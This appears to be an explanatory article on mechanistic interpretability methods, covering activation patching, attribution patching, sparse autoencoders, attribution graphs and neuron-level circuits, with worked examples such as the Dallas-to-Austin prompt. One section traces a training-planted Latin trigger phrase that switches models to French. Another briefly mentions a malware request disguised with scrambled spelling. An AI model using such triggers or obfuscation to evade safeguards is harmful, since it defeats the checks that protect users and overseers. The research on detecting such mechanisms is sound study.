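| Mary, John, Mary | The recipient is now John, who comes second | The recipient's identity and position together |
| John, Mary, Mary | The recipient is now John, who comes first | The recipient's identity alone |
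| Mary, John, Alice | No name repeats | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, and no name repeats | Everything the model does with the names |

The choice of which names to change in the prompt affects which heads a search finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected only one of the three name mover heads when they changed just the repeated name, but nearly every version of the method detected all three when they instead changed the two names in the opening clause.

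### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers don't always have a suitable second prompt, so several other replacements are in use.

| Replacement | Value that goes in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The component may never produce zeros |
| Mean | The component's average over many prompts | The average may not match any real prompt |
| Noise | The activation after random noise is added to some embeddings | Noise can disrupt unrelated computation |
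| Resampled | The activation from another real prompt | It tests only what differs between the prompts |

If a head adds nearly the same vector to every sentence and later layers rely on it, setting the head's output to zero will damage the model's predictions, even if the head has nothing to do with names. Replacing the output with its mean keeps this constant part and removes only what varies. But if a head writes +1 when the first person's name repeats and −1 when the second person's does, its mean is 0, a value that later layers never normally receive from it.

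Heimersheim and Nanda recommend resampled activations because they let a researcher change one property and hold the rest fixed. Resampled activations also keep the model closer to its normal operation. *reward-lens* still offers replacement with zeros when there is no contrasting pair, but warns that this produces activations outside the model's normal range.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with resampling on the Mary and John task. In normal prompts, the name movers gave the recipient an average attention weight of 0.58. Adding noise to the embedding of the second "John" lowered the weight on the recipient to 0.26, compared with 0.21 on the other name. With a resampled prompt, the name movers kept their usual pattern and attended to the new recipient.

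Restoring the four heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference with the resampled prompt (a score of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it with noise. The noise had apparently damaged other information that the name movers needed. A low recovery score after noise therefore doesn't show that the restored component is unimportant.

### Logit difference or probability

The results also depend on which output researchers measure. If they measure probability, a component that adds the same amount to a logit in every run can look important in one experiment and trivial in another, because the softmax is non-linear.

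Measuring probability can also miss components that oppose the prediction. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Patching head 11.10, which reduces the preference for the right name, lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference. With three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt, the original answer's probability was about 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both heads that reduce the preference for the right name.

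The logit difference can also give false positives. A patch that only damages the model may leave it with no preference between the two names, which raises the logit difference from −2 to 0. In the worked example, this would count as a recovery of 0.4, although the patch restored no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately, to see whether the logit for "Mary" rose or only the logit for "John" fell.

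### Causal tracing of factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching, which they called causal tracing, to study where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

For each of 1,000 factual statements, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, for example "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of normal embeddings. They then restored the residual stream at one layer and one position, let the model continue, and measured the probability of the correct answer.

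On average, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the final position.

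Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of the experiment and found that its design made the result look sharper. They collected 145 pairs of prompts in which one subject is replaced with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with these replacements. Using probability instead of the logit difference also made the subject's last token look more important. With replacement subjects, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference.

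The original MLP results also came from restoring several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as adding up the effects of restoring the same layers separately. Single layers showed only a weak peak. This could mean that the layers work together, in which case the joint effect is real but doesn't belong to any one of them. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the results with noise as an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Middle MLP blocks do seem to matter for recalling facts, but the evidence for a narrow site is weaker than the original figures suggest. (Whether causal tracing can guide edits to a model's weights is a separate question.)

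### Restoring and corrupting

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether they are enough to restore the prediction. Researchers can also put corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether the model needs the originals. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures denoising and noising, and stress that one is not a mirror image of the other. The difference is clearest with two components that each receive information from the prompt:

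| Patch | Either component suffices | Both components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one component in the clean run | The prediction survives | The prediction fails |
| Restore one component in the corrupted run | The prediction returns | The prediction stays wrong |

The either-word and both-words cases also arise with components. A search that only corrupts components would miss both members of a redundant pair, and one that only restores them would miss both members of a pair that must work together.

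Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding in the clean run breaks the prediction, so corrupting components one at a time finds the whole circuit. In the corrupted run, restoring the head alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". The prediction does return when only the neuron is restored, even though everything before it is still corrupted.

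A high recovery score can therefore mean that an activation already contains what earlier layers computed. When Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at layer 15, they restored everything that the first 15 or so layers had computed at that position. Their result shows that the information was present by layer 15, but not which layer produced it.

### Path patching

After an ordinary patch, the model recomputes every later layer, so the result is the component's total effect. Path patching changes what a component sends along one route only. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a one-layer transformer, whose output is

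$$f(x) = A\,W_U + m(A + x)\,W_U + x\,W_U$$

Here $A$ is the attention output at the last position, $x$ is the embedding there and $m$ is the MLP block. $A$ appears twice because it reaches the logits directly and also through the MLP block. Replacing only the first $A$ with its counterfactual value gives the direct effect, and replacing only the second gives the indirect effect. If the first replacement lowers the logit difference by 1.0 and the second lowers it by 0.5, replacing both lowers it by 1.5. (This ignores normalisation. In deeper networks, the effects of separate routes often don't add up, because later components combine them nonlinearly.)

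The method can distinguish structures that look the same under ordinary patching. A head may influence the output only by passing information to a second head, or it may also write to the output directly while the second head reads and strengthens its signal. Corrupting the first head changes the output in both cases, but that head has a direct effect only in the second case.

Meng and colleagues used a similar idea to check their account of factual recall. They again restored the stream at the subject's last token, but froze the later MLP blocks at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention instead did not produce the same pattern. So the information restored at the lowest layers had its effect through the middle MLP blocks, which is stronger evidence for their role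 than the height of a peak in the restoration effect.

Testing every path between components takes far more runs than testing every component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large parts such as the residual stream, then moving to individual heads, and testing paths only between components that seem to matter. Zhang and Nanda's searches with ordinary patching recovered only part of the Mary and John circuit, and they concluded that finding the rest had required both path patching and manual inspection.

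### Attribution patching

Even ordinary patching becomes impractical with large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one gradient calculation. For a component with activation $n(x)$ on the original prompt and $n(x')$ on the counterfactual, the estimate is

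$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x)}$$

where $L$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. Suppose the activation is $(2, 0)$ on the original prompt and $(1, 3)$ on the counterfactual, and the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$. The activation changes by $(-1, 3)$, so the estimated effect is $-0.5 - 0.6 = -1.1$. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It estimates what would happen if the counterfactual activation went into the clean run, assuming that the gradient stays constant along the way.

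Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes an important component look unimportant. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one scores 6 higher than the other. The softmax gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.998. If the counterfactual reverses the gap to −6, that weight falls by 0.995, but attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.03 because the gradient at the starting point is so small.

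AtP*, an improved version of the method, fixes this by recomputing the attention weights with the counterfactual values and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The recomputation adds less compute than two forward passes. On Pythia-12B, many of the components that the original method missed were inputs to the attention scores, and this fix produced most of the improvement.

The second situation arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is −1.0 and the indirect effect is +0.9, the total is −0.1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, as +0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of its true size. Among the worst misses, Kramár and colleagues found components whose direct effects were more than 5 times and more than 12 times their total effects.

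To deal with this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would expose the direct effect of −1.0, so the component is less likely to drop out of the ranking. The average is useful for ranking but does not estimate the total effect, because it adds up effects that would cancel in the real network.

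Kramár and colleagues use all these scores to decide which components to test first. A researcher then actually patches the highest-ranked components to remove false positives, and patches random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much the ranking missed. In their comparison, attribution patching found the important components with fewer runs than the other approximations, and AtP* improved on it. Automated searches for circuits use the same approximation for connections between components.

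### When later components compensate

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over most of their function. A reasonable objection is that such an experiment measures how the damaged model behaves, which may differ from how the intact model reached its answer.

The problem also occurs outside the Mary and John task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while models recalled facts and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. However, ablating a layer affected only a small number of later layers.

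Heimersheim and Nanda reply that compensation is usually incomplete, citing McGrath and colleagues' finding that backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6, which is still easy to detect. But the ranking of heads can change, because a head that adds 1.0 and has no backup would appear more important.

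How to interpret the result also depends on why the model compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanism called anti-erasure. A head writes a vector $x$, and later neurons normally write $-0.7x$, leaving $0.3x$. Ablating the head also stops the erasure, so the output loses only $0.3x$ even though no backup has taken over. This is the head's net effect, which ablation measures correctly and direct logit attribution overstates. The paper identifies the final normalisation as another source of self-repair, since removing a head's output also changes the divisor.

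Path patching can measure how much the later components respond. If an ablated head has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.6, later components compensated for the other 1.4. Distinguishing a backup from anti-erasure requires checking what those components did before the ablation. A backup head would have contributed little, while erasing neurons would already have been suppressing the prediction. Restoring components can also reveal redundancy that corrupting them one at a time misses.

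### Patching part of an activation

A residual stream vector contains much more than a name, so replacing all of it changes many things at once. If a single direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) represents the name, a researcher can replace only the part along that direction:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (h' \cdot u)\,u$$

where $h$ is the activation in the run being patched and $h'$ is the activation from the other prompt. This is subspace patching. Ferrando and colleagues describe a method that finds such directions by gradient descent, adjusting them until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

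The patch may mislead by changing the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Imagine an activation made of two numbers. The first is 1 when the repeated name is "John" and −1 when it is "Mary", but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but changing it would affect later components. The "John" prompt then gives $h = (1, 0)$ and the "Mary" prompt gives $h' = (-1, 0)$. Replacing the whole activation has no effect on the output, because only the unused number changes.

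Patching along the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0, -1)$. The second number never takes the value $-1$ on ordinary prompts. The output changes because the patch has activated a dormant pathway, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that $u$ carries the name to the output.

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this possibility an "interpretability illusion". Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered sensible explanations. A direction that the model uses can include a part that later components ignore, so finding such a part doesn't prove that a result is illusory.

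In the example, later components respond to a number that never varies on ordinary prompts. This fact is decisive, so checking for such variation is a better test than checking whether part of the direction goes unused. A researcher can also replace the whole activation. If this has no effect but patching the subspace does, the result needs further investigation, though other information in the activation could also have cancelled the effect.

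### Tracing a language-switching trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods to trace how a hidden trigger works in the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, a family of language models. Gaperon's developers planted the trigger, a Latin phrase of three words (nine tokens), in the training data. When the phrase follows English text, the model switches to French.

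The clean prompts contained the phrase, and the corrupted runs replaced its embeddings with noise. The metric was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, over 100 prompts. The information reached the final position mainly in layers 3 to 7, where no single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect. The ten strongest heads together recovered 20 to 25%, while the last MLP block alone recovered 62%.

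They also corrupted the residual stream at the final position in otherwise clean runs. Doing this at any layer removed the preference for French, and they concluded that no parallel route through other positions could replace the final position. The result is most informative for the middle layers, where later attention heads could have copied the information again from earlier tokens. It is less surprising in the first layers, because the final position holds the phrase's own last token, and in the last layers, because the model computes its prediction from that position.

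Probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the stream between layers 17 and 26 as English, although the French prediction depended on the stream at those layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the one that normally represents language. However, they also found that the normal French direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so the claim about orthogonality is tentative and has weaker support than the finding that the probes missed a necessary signal.

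Noise sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so the main measurements were rerun with common English words in place of the trigger. Most recovery scores changed by about 3 percentage points or less. But at layer 3, restoring the final position recovered 1% with noise and 47% with common words. Noise had apparently damaged the other trigger positions so much that later heads couldn't use the restored information.

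Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the triggers use the same heads as ordinary French and German. In models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, they replaced the real phrases with fake Latin ones of the same length. They then listed the ten heads with the largest patching effects for a trigger and the ten with the largest effects when the preceding text was really in French or German. The lists shared three to six heads, while chance would produce almost no overlap.

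In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out for French in both lists were in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found their largest attention effect in layer 17, though it varied widely between prompts. The two teams used different corrupted inputs and different output measures, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Lasnier and colleagues then ablated the shared heads. This worsened predictions of German text more than ablating random heads did, but in the two larger models it did not do so for French text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it. Other heads may also have compensated for the ablated ones, but the experiment did not test this.

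## Tracing one prediction through features and neurons

Attention heads and MLP blocks are large, and most do many unrelated jobs. Patching can show that an MLP block helps GPT-2 XL recall where the Space Needle is, but the same block has thousands of neurons and also helps with grammar, arithmetic and much else. A more detailed explanation needs smaller units, preferably ones that each represent something a person can recognise.

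Tracing a prediction through individual neurons is difficult because many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. In one image model, researchers found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. When a polysemantic neuron contributes to a prediction, we can't tell from its activation alone what it was responding to.

### Superposition and learned features

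The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple", so the first neuron is active for both. The scheme works if the concepts rarely occur together. If "dog" and "heart" occur at once, their patterns add up to something the network might treat as "apple".

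If concepts are patterns across neurons, researchers can try to recover the patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the function $g$ sets most activations to zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as $x$ has entries. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises many features being active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

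An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the network. It doesn't show how an MLP block turned its input features into its output features, because the block's neurons still lie between them. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

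$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP block. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

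Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer. But the original model may build up the idea of Copenhagen over several layers, with Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If so, the shorter explanation hides this process.

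The team works at Anthropic and trained these transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, from October 2024. The largest Haiku dictionary had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its MLP blocks, the reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer. Even with the largest dictionary, the model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half the test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.) A stand-in this inaccurate can't explain a particular prediction, so they build a corrected one for each prompt, called the local replacement model:

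1. The transcoder's features replace the neurons in every MLP block.
2. At each layer and position, an error term supplies whatever the features failed to reconstruct on this prompt. If one entry of the block's true output is 2.0 and the reconstruction gives 1.7, the error term adds 0.3.
3. The attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps stay fixed at their values from the original run.

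The local replacement model now gives exactly the same logits as the original model on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and a single number can describe each connection. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

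$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effective weight between them. The effective weight adds up every linear route from the vectors that $s$ writes to the vector that $t$ reads, both along the residual stream and through the attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, since those have edges of their own.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and an effective weight of 0.4 on a "say Austin" feature. The edge between them is then 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error term 0.5, the "say Austin" feature receives 4.0 in total and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. The edge weights are exact contributions, as in direct logit attribution, but they divide up the input to a feature as well as the final logit.

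Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It replaces each edge with its absolute value and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In this formula $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the "Austin" logit and "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", that path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.25. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. The table shows the effect of pruning the graph for one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts. Completeness is roughly the share of the inputs to influential nodes that the graph still accounts for.

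| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the program takes absolute values, two features that cancel each other out can both rank highly.

Next, the researcher groups similar features by hand into supernodes. On a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym the model was writing. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. A supernode can also contain features that fit its label poorly. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player.

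The analysis so far describes only the stand-in. To test whether the original model works the same way, the researcher changes the activations of a group of features, writes the result into the original model, and checks whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The Dallas example

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

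The graph contained the two-step route. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals, and these, together with the "Texas" features, activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model was reasoning in two steps and using the shortcut at the same time.

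They then inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Inhibiting "capital" reduced the activity of "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

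In a more demanding test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the intermediate step. They built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found its "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The later steps evidently take a state as input and return its capital, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not do. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some required activating the new features more strongly.

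These interventions are rather forceful because inhibiting a group sets its features to a negative multiple of their original values, and features are never negative in normal operation. The results therefore show that the answer responds to the "Texas" features, but they don't show how much of the original preference for "Austin" came from those features and how much came from the shortcut.

Some of the agreement between graph and model is also automatic, because the procedure overwrites the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and within that range the direct effects on other features must match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed during these tests and usually choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check, because these problems don't affect it. They also chose their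 labels and groups before running the interventions, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

An arithmetic example gave less clear results. To compute 36 + 59, Haiku used one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 of "36", the model answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 of "59" should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separation into two paths but does not show exactly what the model does when one is missing.

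### Planning a rhyme

A prediction can depend on something the model worked out many tokens earlier. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, so the model was already considering rhymes before it began the second line.

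To test this, the researchers suppressed those features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. A heat map over the input would have to highlight the line break as the reason for "rabbit", which most readers would take for a mistake.

Features for planned words appeared in only about half the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some of the planned words, and the graphs can't show which is the case.

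### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The estimate is their own judgement, and outsiders can't rerun the Haiku experiments because Anthropic doesn't release that model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building the graphs on popular models with public weights, so outsiders can test the method on those models.

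Error terms are one cause of failure. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

More generally, because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attends to a particular token. Consider a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" in the output, but not why the head attends to it. For the same reason, a graph for the Mary and John prompt would miss most of the effect of the second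 "John".

The omission can remove almost the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but the graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They had to look further to find three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these were important.

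Attention weights could have explanations of their own. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ multiplies the two residual streams together, so if each stream is a sum of feature vectors $u$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} u_{p,i}\, W_{QK}\, u_{q,j}^{\top}$$

In the Sally example, a large term might pair "the current token is Aunt" at the end of the text with "the previous token was Aunt" at "Sally". But with 235 features at each position, a single head has about 55,000 feature pairs for every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that some attention behaviour is spread across several heads, in which case examining one head at a time could be misleading.

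The graphs also show only active features, although a prediction can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they needed to suspect beforehand what they would find.

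Finally, the stand-in may compute the answer differently from the original model even when the two agree on a prompt, just as $3x$ and $x^2$ are equal at $x = 3$ but not at $x = 4$. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. When they ablated features in the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. The graphs are therefore good enough for choosing which connections to test, but a long chain of edges needs checking in the original model.

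### Returning to neurons

Researchers became less confident in learned features after 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that features with precise labels often turned out to be vague on closer inspection. Larger dictionaries don't necessarily help, because they tend to split general concepts into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

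Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work tested neurons unfairly. Some comparisons of features with neurons had treated the entries of an MLP block's output vector as the neurons, but each entry mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's own activation.

Their main experiment was on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Fixing all the other neurons at their average activations should preserve the logit difference between the two verbs, and fixing only the circuit's neurons should destroy it.

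Using activations instead of output entries made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, which multiplies each activation by a gradient computed with attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps held fixed. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. RelP also needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten.

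The result removes one reason for assuming that neurons must be worse, but it has a narrow basis. Agreement between a subject and a verb is a simple choice between two forms of a word, and averaging over 300 prompts gives a circuit for the task rather than for one prediction. The Llama comparison also used a single published family of SAEs, so better dictionaries might do better. (Arora and colleagues report supporting results with two Gemma 2 models and another set of SAEs.)

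They also repeated the Dallas example with neurons, using the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons for the prompt. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

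In a majority of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state, such as "Texas", instead of the capital.

It is encouraging to find the same steps in a different model with different units, although Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for, and the 23 neurons are only 9% of those the method selected. Some of the labels also fit loosely. An automatic labelling system described one "Dallas" neuron as responding mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron as responding to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

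### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the idea of polysemantic neurons, but now argued that researchers had mostly misread the evidence. He wrote that the neuron for cats and cars detects a pointed V shape. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

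Cammarata calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to strings of encoded text and to some Bengali. These seemed unrelated until he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, and found that both involved "pr" words.

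Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes long passages of the essay, including an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, and that he didn't yet understand 2 to 4%. He describes the audit as preliminary. His employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026.

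Readers quickly compared the 90% with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata's earlier work at OpenAI had interpreted, but Mowshowitz warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A closer comparison is Cammarata's new estimate for the same model, made with modern AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points, but the estimate depends much more on what counts as one meaning.

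Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Both sides have a point, but the V-shape example supports Cammarata better than the "iy" example does. Someone could use the V-shape label to predict which new images should and should not activate the neuron, then check those predictions. A person who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it also responds to "do it yourself". The neuron's history may connect the two meanings, but anyone using the label to predict the neuron's behaviour would need both.

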